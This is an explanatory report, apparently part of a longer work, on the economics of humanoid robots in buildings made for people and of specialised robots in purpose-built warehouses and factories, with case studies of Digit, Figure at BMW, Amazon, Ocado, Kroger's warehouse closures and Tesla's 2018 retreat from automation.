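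The South's change of railway gauge was quick because bridges, embankments and stations could stay where they were. Converting a warehouse with aisles to dense racking changes almost everything inside the walls. The railways are a closer comparison for interface standards, where each owner makes a small change and the hard part is getting everyone to make the same one. The agreed size doesn't have to be the best. Engineers tend to think a gauge wider than the American standard is better for speed, stability and load, so the South may have given up better track to be compatible with its neighbours.

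### What the Boston fire did to land values

In November 1872, a fire destroyed hundreds of buildings in the centre of Boston. The city was growing fast, but many of its buildings dated from when it was smaller and poorer. An owner who put up a better building paid the whole cost, while part of the benefit went to neighbours, whose street became more attractive. So owners upgraded less, and later, than would have been best for them as a group.

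Hornbeck and Keniston's *Creative Destruction* (2017) used Boston's Great Fire of 1872 to test whether the city was held back because rebuilding pays mainly when neighbours rebuild too. If so, burned land should become more valuable after a large fire but not after a fire in a single building. Land values rose substantially on the burned plots and on unburned plots nearby. Earlier fires in single buildings typically had no such effect, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017).

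The fire added about $13 million to land values, slightly more than the $12 million that the destroyed buildings had been worth. By 1882, buildings in the affected area were worth an estimated 67% more than they would have been without the fire. These figures leave out the 13 people who died and anything the fire destroyed besides buildings, so they don't show that the fire was good for Boston. They do suggest that owners would have gained from planning to rebuild at the same time. A slow-growing town might have gained much less, and Boston had almost no rules that could have forced out its worst buildings.

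Even with the buildings gone, owners did not agree on a new layout. They mostly resisted the city's attempts to take land for wider streets, and plans to bring all the bootmakers into one street largely failed. Owners wanted to rebuild quickly on their own land. An industrial estate with many owners could have the same trouble widening its lanes for driverless vehicles, even if every building on it were due for replacement.

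### Humanoids may keep old layouts in use

A humanoid in an ordinary warehouse is a kind of adapter, like the hoists on the southern railways. An adapter lowers the yearly cost of keeping two things that don't match, which weakens the reason to change either one. If a better hoist had cut the Cincinnati company's yearly cost from the mismatch by three-quarters, its conversion would have taken 6.4 years to pay for itself instead of 1.6, ignoring interest.

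Prolonging an old layout in this way isn't necessarily a loss. In the earlier worked example, the firm is right to keep its building if its humanoids work at full human speed, and Liebowitz and Margolis would call that first-degree path dependence.

Keeping old buildings can cost the industry money if rebuilding gets cheaper with practice. Suppose the example's $20 million price falls steadily to $10 million over the first 20 sites as engineers learn from each rebuild. Each later firm would then pay about $4.02 million a year for a rebuilt site, compared with $4.16 million for an old site with humanoids. But the first 20 firms would together pay about $7.8 million a year more than if they had kept their old buildings, so the industry would gain only if about 54 more firms followed them. Even if hundreds would follow, cheap humanoids could keep the industry in its old buildings, because no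 firm wants to be among the first 20. An operator with many warehouses could avoid this problem by rebuilding its own sites one after another.

Humanoids also get cheaper and better as more are sold, so a slow start for rebuilding could widen the gap by leaving more sales to humanoids. But the humanoids in the example last only three years. Each time they wear out, the owner can reconsider, and can still convert the building, sell it or staff it with people.

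### Machine-shaped sites may be hard to return to people

An owner might have several reasons to bring people back into a site designed for machines. The maker of its shuttles might close, leaving no source of spare parts, or demand might fall so far that the machines are no longer profitable. A new tenant might also handle different goods.

To let people work in a warehouse with racking too dense to walk through, the owner would have to remove some of it to make aisles. If the aisles took up half the floor, the building would hold about half as much. It would also need lighting and exits wherever people worked, shelf labels they could read, and staff who knew how to run a warehouse by hand. Adding such features to a finished building usually costs more than including them from the start. Without a manual fallback, a machine failure could also endanger people who depend on the machines' output.

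Rollet found that the fixed cost of redevelopment in New York rises sharply with the size of the existing building. A warehouse is simpler to demolish than a tower, but a very large one full of fixed machinery could still be too expensive to replace for a long time. An individual owner therefore risks more by building a site designed around machines than by buying humanoids. Whether the loss was avoidable depends on what the developer knew. If the developer failed to foresee a supplier's collapse, that would be second-degree path dependence. If the supplier was already in trouble and the developer still left out a few cheap ways to get out of the design, that would be closer to the third degree.

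### Could general-purpose robots reduce lock-in?

Supporters of general-purpose robots can reply that these machines make every layout easier to leave. A robot that can work in an old warehouse might also work in a new one, so its owner would lose less by moving. The robot might do some of the demolition and construction too.

The reply is persuasive about skills. According to David, QWERTY persisted because machines were cheap to alter but each typist had to be retrained separately. Once developers have taught one robot a new layout, however, they can copy the software to thousands of others. Recordings of people at work do favour existing ways of working, but adding new recordings costs much less than retraining a workforce.

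It is also partly right about buildings. If robots did enough of the work to halve the cost of the $20 million rebuild, the new site would be cheaper than the old one, even if humanoids in the old one worked at full human speed. Humanoids that were good at construction could then weaken the case for using humanoids in old buildings. But robots would not halve the price of land or recover the output lost during the rebuild. A humanoid is also little use inside dense racking, so it can move only to new sites where designers have left room for it.

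Robots help least where owners have to agree or a rule has to change. Faster workers could have shortened the day and a half it took to move the tracks in 1886, but the railways had already spent about ten months deciding and preparing, after years in which few wanted to go first. In Rollet's simulations of New York, relaxing the zoning rules increased construction and improved affordability substantially more than reducing construction costs did.

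## What humanoid robots do in buildings made for people

Most of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to places where they weren't expected to do a worker's job. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Laboratories, schools, shows and government data-collection centres took 69% of them, down from 83.8% in 2025. In data-collection centres, people steer the robots through tasks to record training data, so the robots don't replace any workers.

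Counterpoint Research (2026), a rival firm, counted over 22,000 robots in the same six months. More than 60% were for entertainment, performance, research and data production, and about 19% were for guiding or serving customers. Another 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, roughly 4,000 robots in total. Makers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places.

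Estimates of factory use vary widely. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, puts about half of Chinese demand in factories. Her figure may include undelivered orders. Some of the demand also comes from public policy. IDC attributes part of China's growth to local governments, industrial parks and state-owned firms that promote purchases, according to 胡's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026).

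### Why the counts differ

Four counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to over 30,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives the lowest, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the highest, from a Chinese trade alliance. The industry report mentioned earlier gives a figure above all four, at over 40,000.

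| Counted by | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Chinese trade alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given | not given |

IDC counts more robots in total than Counterpoint, but fewer from each of the two largest makers. Other makers account for about 11,000 robots in IDC's count and about 5,000 in Counterpoint's, so IDC probably includes more small makers or more kinds of machine. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) describes its count as also covering partly human-like designs.

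Firms also differ in which robots they count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots that customers have installed, while IDC's figure of 18,000 for the same year covers robots that makers shipped. Morgan Stanley's forecasts include only sales to outside customers and leave out prototypes, trials and robots that makers use themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

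None of these totals shows how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand of them were doing work. Many humanoids are also too small to take over a person's workstation. CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. Unitree's best-selling G1 is about 1.3 metres tall.

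Small models also pull down the average price, which fell in a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The earlier worked example uses about the same price, but a buyer can't assume that $30,000 pays for a robot that can do a full day's warehouse work.

### Digit in warehouses and factories

Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. It stands 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall and lifts 35 pounds (16 kg), according to the investment researchers at Sacra. At a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it moves plastic boxes called totes from mobile robots to a conveyor.

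GXO confirms that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024, and Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO. Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked or how fast they moved totes. If the robots worked on 500 days, 100,000 totes would be 200 a day, which one person could probably move in a couple of hours. Digit may be much faster than this while it is working, since the total is a minimum and the robots could have been idle for long periods.

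Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means one tote in 50 goes wrong, there would be about four errors in a day of 200 totes. The figure excludes time when the robot is stopped, and Agility doesn't publish how often a person has to help.

Agility's other customers have only a few robots each. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, says Digit is deployed at nine customer sites and has run for 65,000 hours in total. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) describes the nine as sites where Digit is in use or soon will be. The parts maker Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven and were deploying three in April.

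Agility's sales were correspondingly small, at about $1.8 million in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it from related parties (customers with other ties to the company). In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362, about what it would earn from renting out three or four robots at the price it quotes for its next model, Digit v5.

Crowe gives that price as $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. A customer can also buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Spread over five years, without interest, the robot costs about $107,000 a year to rent or $80,000 to own. If a worker costs $45,000 a year, as in the earlier example, a rented Digit has to replace about 2.4 workers to break even and an owned one about 1.8. The robot could do this by working two or three shifts at close to human speed. GXO's chief executive says its humanoids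 have not yet earned a return but expects one in a couple of years.

Digit also needs its own space. The market blog New Market Pitch says in *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) that every current Digit works in a cage or separate zone because it can't yet detect people. But Rojas (2026) writes in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* that Digit needs no safety cage. The disagreement probably comes from mixing up two generations of the robot. In June 2026, Agility's co-founder told investors that "upcoming versions" would be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

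So GXO kept its floors and conveyor but had to give up some space that people could otherwise use. Sacra also lists charging docks and work-cell kits among Agility's products. The deployment fee is $20,000 to $25,000 per robot, close to the $30,000 of setup work that made rebuilding cheaper in the earlier example.

### Figure's robots at BMW

In November 2025, the American company Figure published unusually detailed results from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported that its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. The robots had to place each part within 5 mm of its target. By Figure's account, they ran for about 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars.

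That works out at three parts a car. Figure gave a cycle time of 84 seconds, so 30,000 cycles should have taken about 700 hours, and the robots presumably spent the rest of their running time waiting, stopped or doing other work. Figure put placement accuracy above 99% per shift, but at the trial's average of 72 parts an hour, a ten-hour shift could still include up to seven misplaced parts. The company's target was no human intervention during a shift, but that doesn't show how often people stepped in.

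The welding station was already arranged for machines. The fixture kept each part in a known place, the racks held a small range of parts, and people didn't work beside the welding arms. Figure 02 took over the job of carrying parts from the store to the automated cell, which a person had done before. The job is useful, but it doesn't test whether a humanoid can manage in an ordinary building.

In early 2026, BMW announced a pilot of AEON, a robot from the Swedish company Hexagon, in battery assembly and parts production at its Leipzig plant. AEON has a human-like torso and arms but moves on wheels. BMW first tested it in December 2025 and planned to begin the pilot in the summer of 2026.

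Tesla's Optimus has less of a public record. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the company's factories weren't yet using the robot in any material way, and O'Brien still called it a prototype in June. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025.

### Factories, shops and parks in China

Chinese factories have published some strong results from short trials. Nexithon Technologies describes one in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and the time to make a seat-belt component fell from 18 seconds to 12.9. These figures are consistent, since the robot averaged one task every 12.6 seconds and so hardly paused. But the true error rate could still be as high as 0.13% at the 95% confidence level, or about three errors a shift. A factory would need weeks of results to rule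 that out.

Counterpoint reports that AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot has tested its robots at the battery maker CATL. Like AEON, the G2 and Galbot's robots move on wheels. Factory floors are flat, so these robots can use human-height benches and fixtures without legs.

Shop work is less repetitive, and robots seem to do it more slowly. AgiBot advertises a 24-hour trial in which six G2 robots completed 1,730 tasks at a Shanghai convenience store, or about one task per robot every five minutes. That may be enough for a quiet shop at night, when a human worker would be paid for doing little.

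The largest service deployment is at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China. More than 300 AgiBot robots began work there in September 2026, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026), a promotional article. They perform, guide visitors, serve in shops and play table tennis for eight hours a day. The same article says 100 more greet customers and explain products in a cookware company's shops. A robot in these jobs can succeed by attracting a crowd, which a conveyor wouldn't do, so its human shape is useful for reasons that have little to do with fitting the building. The park places its robots at more than a hundred set locations, where staff can presumably arrange power, space and queues around them.

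Most of these deployments needed some changes to the building, so the claim that humanoids need none is not literally true. The robots need chargers, and many rely on separate zones, fixed positions or fixtures. However, none of the published accounts mentions new floors, wider doors or different racking. These small retrofits cost far less than the $20 million rebuild in the earlier example, but that cost must be compared with the benefit of robots that so far do only one or two jobs at each site.

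### Hands and touch

Most of this work requires little dexterity. Digit's hands are more like claws than human hands, and the totes it carries have rims that are easy to hold. Rodney Brooks bases his doubts about robot hands on the data that developers use.

Speech and image recognition improved greatly when developers trained large networks on huge collections of recordings. Brooks points out that engineers had already spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in forms that keep what people hear and see. They have no comparable tradition for touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people use constantly to adjust their grip. In an experiment Brooks cites, a person took about four times as long to light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed the fingertips. A video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record the forces on their fingers, and a person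 steering a robot remotely usually feels little of what it touches. More recordings of these kinds may therefore never supply the missing information about touch.

The numbed person still lit the match, which suggests, in reply to Brooks, that sight and practice can partly make up for missing touch. Even a slow robot can be profitable if it is cheap and works all night. A robot can also estimate force from the current in its motors, or learn by trial and error in simulation, where software can calculate every contact.

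Results from 2026 give some support to each side. Sewing robots from the Chinese company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, according to Nexithon Technologies. This is progress, because cloth bends and sticks together, but three failures in every hundred pieces would still keep a person busy on a fast line. In January, Figure released a film in which its newer robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher for about four minutes without remote control. This counts against Brooks's pessimism about learning, although a film can't show how often the robot fails. The robot also had touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, so Figure evidently agrees with Brooks that ordinary video isn't enough.

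The deployments support a narrower version of his view. Robots can now learn many tasks that involve rigid objects or a limited range of soft ones, especially if the work stays the same all day. There is much less evidence that one robot can take over a job where the objects keep changing, which is the kind of job that would justify a general-purpose body.

### Batteries

Sacra puts Digit's running time under heavy use at two to three hours, similar to the figures for other humanoids. A robot that ran for two and a half hours and then charged for one could still work about 17 hours a day, twice as long as a person on a single shift. To keep one station staffed without a break, the owner would need about 1.4 robots, plus chargers and the floor space for them.

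Swapping batteries would nearly remove the gap, but a person or another machine has to swap them. A wheeled robot can carry a heavier battery low in its base, where the weight makes it more stable. A walking robot has to lift the extra weight with every step, which uses some of the added energy.

### Many joints, many ways to fail

A typical industrial arm has six powered joints. A humanoid with two dexterous hands usually has several dozen, and a more elaborate design could have up to 200. If each joint works for a whole shift with probability p, and failures are independent, the probability that all n joints work is

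P = pⁿ

With p = 0.9999, each joint fails in only one shift out of 10,000.

| Joints | All work for a whole shift | Average shifts between failures | Failures per shift among 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.94% | about 1,670 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 99.50% | about 200 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 98.02% | about 50 | 2 |

A firm with 100 arms would see a failure about once every 17 shifts. With 100 of the 200-joint robots, it would see two failures a shift, so it would need its own repair staff and some spare robots.

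This simple model leaves out several factors. One hot afternoon, bad batch of parts or fall can damage several joints, so they don't fail independently. Joints also carry different loads. At BMW, Figure found that the forearm broke down most often because it packed motors and moving cables into a small space. Failures also become more likely as parts wear with age. A robot with one broken finger, however, may be able to keep working.

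Repair time matters as much as the failure rate. A 50-joint robot that fails every 200 shifts is available 99.5% of the time if a repair takes one shift, but only about 95% if a spare part takes ten shifts to arrive. Errors in perception and grip are probably a bigger problem than joint failures or repair time. At 200 tasks a day, Digit's 2% error rate per task would cause about four interruptions, far more than joint failures would cause even in the 200-joint robot.

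Comparing one humanoid with one arm is also unfair to humanoids. An automated line with 30 arms has 180 joints, and if the arms work in sequence, one failure can stop the whole line. A humanoid that fails stops only its own station, and a spare can walk over and take its place.

### Why a balancing robot is hard to stop

An emergency stop on an industrial machine usually ends by cutting the power. On a robot arm, brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A walking robot has to keep balancing, so it falls over when the power is cut. Locking its joints doesn't help much, because a rigid robot can topple too.

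The average humanoid in the IEEE study group's count weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres in a fall, it releases about 450 joules, as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from 4.6 metres. A person nearby may have no time to move. The robot might also be carrying something, or fall across an exit route.

Engineers could have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off. This is often safer, but the robot keeps moving for a second or two, which is dangerous if its arm is crushing someone or its control software has failed. The designer therefore has to weigh the risk of a fall against the risk of continued movement, and the right choice depends on what has gone wrong. Factories with flat floors can avoid most of the problem by using wheeled robots.

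Existing standards for industrial robots largely assume machines that are stable without power. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. New Market Pitch estimates that final approval is three to four years away. Until then, buyers have to assess the danger without an agreed test for these robots, and the simplest precaution is to keep people out of reach. Digit did pass a safety inspection at a customer's site in November 2025, carried out by a laboratory that the American workplace regulator recognises.

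Keeping robots and people apart can take up a lot of the space in an existing building. Brooks recommends that people stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, which means keeping about 28 square metres clear around each one. Agility is trying to remove the need for separation with Digit v5. Quartz (2026) describes the robot as designed for spaces shared with people, and New Market Pitch says the company hopes to make it safe for such work in early 2027.

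### Homes

Homes have stairs, clutter, children and pets, and people can't fence off the kitchen while a robot works. A human-shaped robot would have its clearest advantage in homes, but they are also the hardest places to make one work. IDC reports that households in China have begun to buy humanoids, but these are small, cheap models for children's education and companionship, and they don't do housework.

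NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, is meant to do household chores. It weighs about 30 kg, so a fall would release less than half the energy of the average humanoid's. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it said one of its employees could steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. In a test by *The Wall Street Journal* that month, a person controlled NEO throughout, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

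Figure's dishwasher video three months later suggests that robots can do some of this alone, at least in a kitchen the developer chose. Doing it in thousands of different kitchens is much harder. Until robots can, remote operation lets the maker sell a useful product and collect training data from real homes, but it also lets a stranger see inside the house. 1X lets owners approve each session and mark areas the robot must not enter. An owner who refuses the sessions gets only the chores that NEO can already do alone.

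## What specialised robots do in buildings made for them

A firm that needs a new warehouse can plan the whole building around one kind of machine. Amazon has done this on the largest scale. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots working in more than 300 buildings.

### Shelf-carrying vehicles at Amazon

Many of these robots descend from vehicles made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million, according to Moulin. In these warehouses, goods sit in free-standing fabric shelves called pods. When a customer orders toothpaste, software chooses a pod that holds some. A flat vehicle, which navigates by codes stuck to the floor, drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage area. A worker takes out the toothpaste, and the vehicle carries the pod away.

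The system saves labour mainly because nobody walks between shelves. Suppose a worker in an ordinary warehouse spends 20 seconds walking to each item and 10 seconds picking it up, and so picks 120 items an hour. If the pods arrive without a gap, the same worker can pick 360 an hour. But if each vehicle takes four minutes for a round trip and brings one wanted item, the station needs 24 vehicles to keep the worker busy. This is one reason Amazon has so many robots. *Amazon just deployed its one-millionth robot in its warehouses* (Tom's Hardware) compares the number of robots with Amazon's 1.56 million employees, but most of the robots only carry things, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much work they have taken over.

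Amazon uses other vehicles for later steps. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) describes Pegasus, which carries single packages on a small conveyor belt, and Proteus, which moves carts. People still unload lorries, fill many of the pods, pick most of the awkward items and repair the machines.

Amazon rarely publishes staffing figures for single buildings, but it says its five-storey site in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in late 2024, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than older sites. According to internal documents that *The New York Times* described in October 2025, the site's total workforce in its first year was about a quarter smaller than it would have been without the automation. The documents forecast a reduction of about half by 2026. Both claims could be true, because maintenance staff are a small part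 of a warehouse's workforce. The second relies on Amazon's estimate of how many people the site would have needed without the automation.

### Storage grids and climbing robots

Pods can be only as tall as a worker at the station can reach, which wastes the space above them. A storage grid uses much more of the building's height. The Norwegian company AutoStore sells grids for many kinds of goods, and the British company Ocado developed its own for groceries. Both systems stack plastic bins directly on top of each other, with no aisles for people, under a metal frame with rails along the top. Robots drive on the rails, stop above a stack, lower a gripper and pull up a bin.

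To reach a bin further down, the robots first have to move every bin above it. In a stack of h bins, reaching one at random means moving (h − 1) / 2 others on average, or 7.5 in a stack of 16. In practice the number is lower, because robots put used bins back on top, which keeps popular goods near the surface. If customers order a day ahead, the robots can also dig out the bins before they are needed.

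In an invented example, shelves cover 45% of an ordinary warehouse's floor and people can reach up to 2 metres, so each square metre of floor provides 0.9 cubic metres of storage. A grid 5 metres tall that covers 85% of the floor provides 4.25 cubic metres, nearly five times as much. AutoStore advertises a fourfold gain. The gain is smaller compared with warehouses that use tall racks and forklifts.

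Exotec's robots drive along the floor and climb the racks, up to about 12 metres, to take out one bin. They don't have to move other bins to reach it, but they need narrow aisles, which a storage grid doesn't.

| What the building must provide | Shelf-carrying vehicles | Storage grid | Climbing robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Flat and clean, with codes to steer by | Level, and strong enough for tall stacks of full bins | Level, so that tall racks line up with the robots |
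| Aisles | Lanes as wide as a pod | None inside the grid | One robot wide |
| Lighting | At work stations and for repairs | At work stations and for repairs | At work stations and for repairs |
| Packaging | Goods must fit a shelf compartment | Goods must fit a standard bin and its weight limit | Goods must fit a standard bin and its weight limit |

Someone has to unpack delivered goods and put them into the pods or bins, and bulky items such as televisions and garden chairs have to go somewhere else.

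### What Ocado's warehouses achieve

In Ocado's British warehouses, people and robots together handled 245 items per hour of labour in the financial year 2025, up from 227 a year earlier, according to Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026). The newest warehouse, in Luton, reached a record of 318. Ocado Retail, the online supermarket that Ocado Group owns jointly with Marks & Spencer, reported an earlier Luton peak of 286 in its *Ocado Annual Report 2025* (2025). The report gives this as over 70% more than at the old Hatfield site, which suggests that Hatfield's figure was below 170.

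Better robots account for only part of the increase. Ocado Retail also raised the share of its warehouse capacity in use from 75% at the end of its 2023 financial year to a peak of 94% in February 2025. A busier warehouse handles more items with the same supervisors and other fixed staff, so output per hour would have risen even with the old machines.

Even at 245 items an hour, a large grocery business still needs many people. Ocado Retail handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, according to *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (Retail Times, 2026). If each order contains about 45 items, picking and handling them takes roughly 100,000 hours of labour a week, equivalent to about 2,700 full-time workers, not counting delivery drivers.

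Picking is the main job left to automate inside the building. Ocado mounts robotic arms on the grid to move items from one bin to another. The arms picked 30% of the volume at Luton at the end of 2024 (Ocado Group, 2025) and about half at the most advanced site a year later.

Warehouse costs, including labour, were 6% of Ocado Retail's sales, according to Ocado Group's *Full Year Results 2025*. That figure doesn't show what the machines cost Ocado Group, which built them. The group earned £178 million before interest and depreciation (the cost of its buildings, equipment and software, spread over their lives). Depreciation and write-downs came to £411 million, and the group reported a profit only because of a £783 million accounting gain on its stake in Ocado Retail. Much of the £411 million comes from software development and from foreign warehouses that are still filling up, so it could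 fall relative to sales. Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (June 2026) reported growing doubts among investors about whether it will.

Construction has become faster. Auchan's warehouse outside Warsaw, which is small by Ocado's standards, opened within a year after digging began. Another European retailer agreed in July 2026 to a large site, which Ocado Group (2026) expects to open in its 2028 financial year, about 16 to 28 months after the agreement.

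Ocado Retail still pays full fees for the Hatfield warehouse, which opened in 2002 and closed in 2023. Ocado Group still counts the site's 14 modules (units of warehouse capacity) among the 122 it calls "live".

### Lights-out factories

The best-known lights-out factory belongs to FANUC, which makes robots near Mount Fuji. According to an account from the early 2000s that journalists still repeat, robots there built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. When Xiaomi opened a newer lights-out factory in Beijing in 2024, the company said it could run around the clock and make 10 million phones a year, starting with folding models.

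Policy Gradients also reports that both companies' plants run with minimal human supervision, but describes the robots' motions as highly repetitive. People have to reprogram the robots whenever the production process changes. Both plants therefore make a narrow range of products in very large numbers. Neither company appears to publish how often technicians go in.

Ten million phones a year is about one every three seconds, so the rate of one a second in some press reports can't be right for this factory. FANUC's 30 days would be hard to reach on a long assembly line. Suppose the line has 200 arms with six joints each, and each joint fails in one shift out of 10,000, as in the earlier reliability example. With three shifts a day, one of the joints would fail about every three days. A factory can run for longer if its parts are much more reliable, or if many separate cells do the same work,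 so that one failure leaves the others running. Machining metal parts suits this arrangement well, because people can load the raw metal during the day and leave the machines to cut it at night.

Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Policy Gradients describes wiring as one of the last almost entirely manual jobs in car manufacturing, because wires bend and the layouts are complex. Some clothing manufacturers adapt the material instead of the robot, stiffening fabric with chemicals so that an ordinary machine can handle it like sheet metal.

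### How many industrial robots there are

Industrial robots are common, though fully unattended factories are rare. According to the IFR, 5 million industrial robots are now in use, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories added roughly 600,000 in 2025, including 354,000 in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers installed 96,400 of China's new robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. The United States came second to China with almost 38,500 installations.

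The IFR forecasts 655,000 industrial robot installations worldwide in 2026, or nearly 330,000 per half-year. Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year, so new industrial robots outnumbered them by roughly 80 to one. But humanoid shipments are growing much faster.

These totals exclude most warehouse vehicles, which the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts separately as professional service robots. Of the almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The totals also don't measure how many buildings firms have designed around machines. Many industrial robots work in fenced cells inside factories where people do most of the other jobs, so the totals are better evidence that firms use specialised robots than that they rebuild whole sites for them.

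### Why automated grocery warehouses closed

The American supermarket chain Kroger partnered with Ocado in 2018 and opened a series of automated warehouses for home delivery. Mistry reported in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge* that Kroger decided in late 2025 to close three of the warehouses and record a $2.6 billion charge. The charge probably covers lost value elsewhere in the automated network as well as at those three sites. Kroger also paid Ocado £261 million in closure fees.

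The three automated Ocado warehouses that Kroger closed in January 2026 had opened in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, according to Warehouse Automation's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers*. They ran for about two and a half to four and a half years. (The article's claim that some lasted "barely 18 months" doesn't fit its dates.) None ran for the five years or so that, according to Moulin, specialised robots usually take to pay for themselves.

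Kroger and the Canadian chain Sobeys together closed four of their 11 Ocado warehouses. Ocado says Kroger's closed sites mostly handled low volumes, and blames location and network planning at several early sites. Sobeys closed its Calgary warehouse because the local market was smaller and grew more slowly than it had expected. Ocado has a reason to blame the locations rather than its machines, but low volume alone could easily have made the warehouses unprofitable.

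A chain that doesn't have an automated warehouse can pay people to collect online orders from the shelves of its shops. The warehouse is cheaper if the chain has more than N orders a year, where

N = F / (c_shop − c_auto)

- F is the yearly fixed cost of the automated warehouse, including its capital cost.
- c_shop is the cost of picking and delivering one order from a shop.
- c_auto is the same cost for an order from the warehouse, leaving out F.

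With invented figures of $30 million for F, $12 for a shop order and $4 for a warehouse order, the warehouse needs 3.75 million orders a year to match the shop's cost per order. With only 2 million, each warehouse order costs $19. Distance can raise the number needed, because shops are usually close to customers, while one large warehouse has to serve a whole region. If longer drives add $3 to each warehouse order, the warehouse needs 6 million orders a year.

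Kroger returned some of the work to its shops and expanded its use of the delivery companies Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats. Retail Insight Network's *Kroger shuts three fulfilment centres* reports that the company expected the changes to add $400 million to its online operating profit in 2026. In these regions, having people fill orders in ordinary shops cost less than using a robotic warehouse. Shops have to stay open for other customers anyway, so using them for online orders requires little new investment.

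Other retailers have since taken more care to have enough orders for their automated warehouses. Bon Preu, in Spain, built up its online sales with less automated methods before ordering a fully automated warehouse. The European retailer whose site opens in Ocado's 2028 financial year plans to move its existing online orders there, which should fill just over half of the capacity from the start. There is still demand for the systems. The Danish online supermarket nemlig became an Ocado partner in August 2026, according to ISN Magazine's *Ocado and nemlig* (2026). Volumes at Ocado's warehouses outside Britain grew by 26% in 2025, excluding the four that closed.

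### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Tesla had plenty of demand for its Model 3, but it automated the factory before it had settled how to build the car. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 but was making only about 2,000 a week in March 2018. In April, Elon Musk said Tesla had installed a complicated network of conveyor belts to bring parts to the line, then removed it because it didn't work. He wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake".

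One Tesla robot was supposed to lay a fibreglass mat on each battery pack, but it had trouble picking up the soft material. When engineers looked into the mat's purpose, they found that the car didn't need it. A worker could have placed the mats by hand until someone discovered this, but Tesla spent time and money automating a step it later removed.

In June 2018, Tesla added an assembly line in a large tent beside the factory, with simple equipment and more manual work. At the end of that month, Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week, with roughly a fifth coming from the tent and most from the main line. Robots continued to weld the bodies. Tesla's experience suggests only that it's risky to build fixed equipment around a process that is still changing.

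Even with its experience, Amazon sometimes misjudges a design. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology.

### How AI makes specialised machines more flexible

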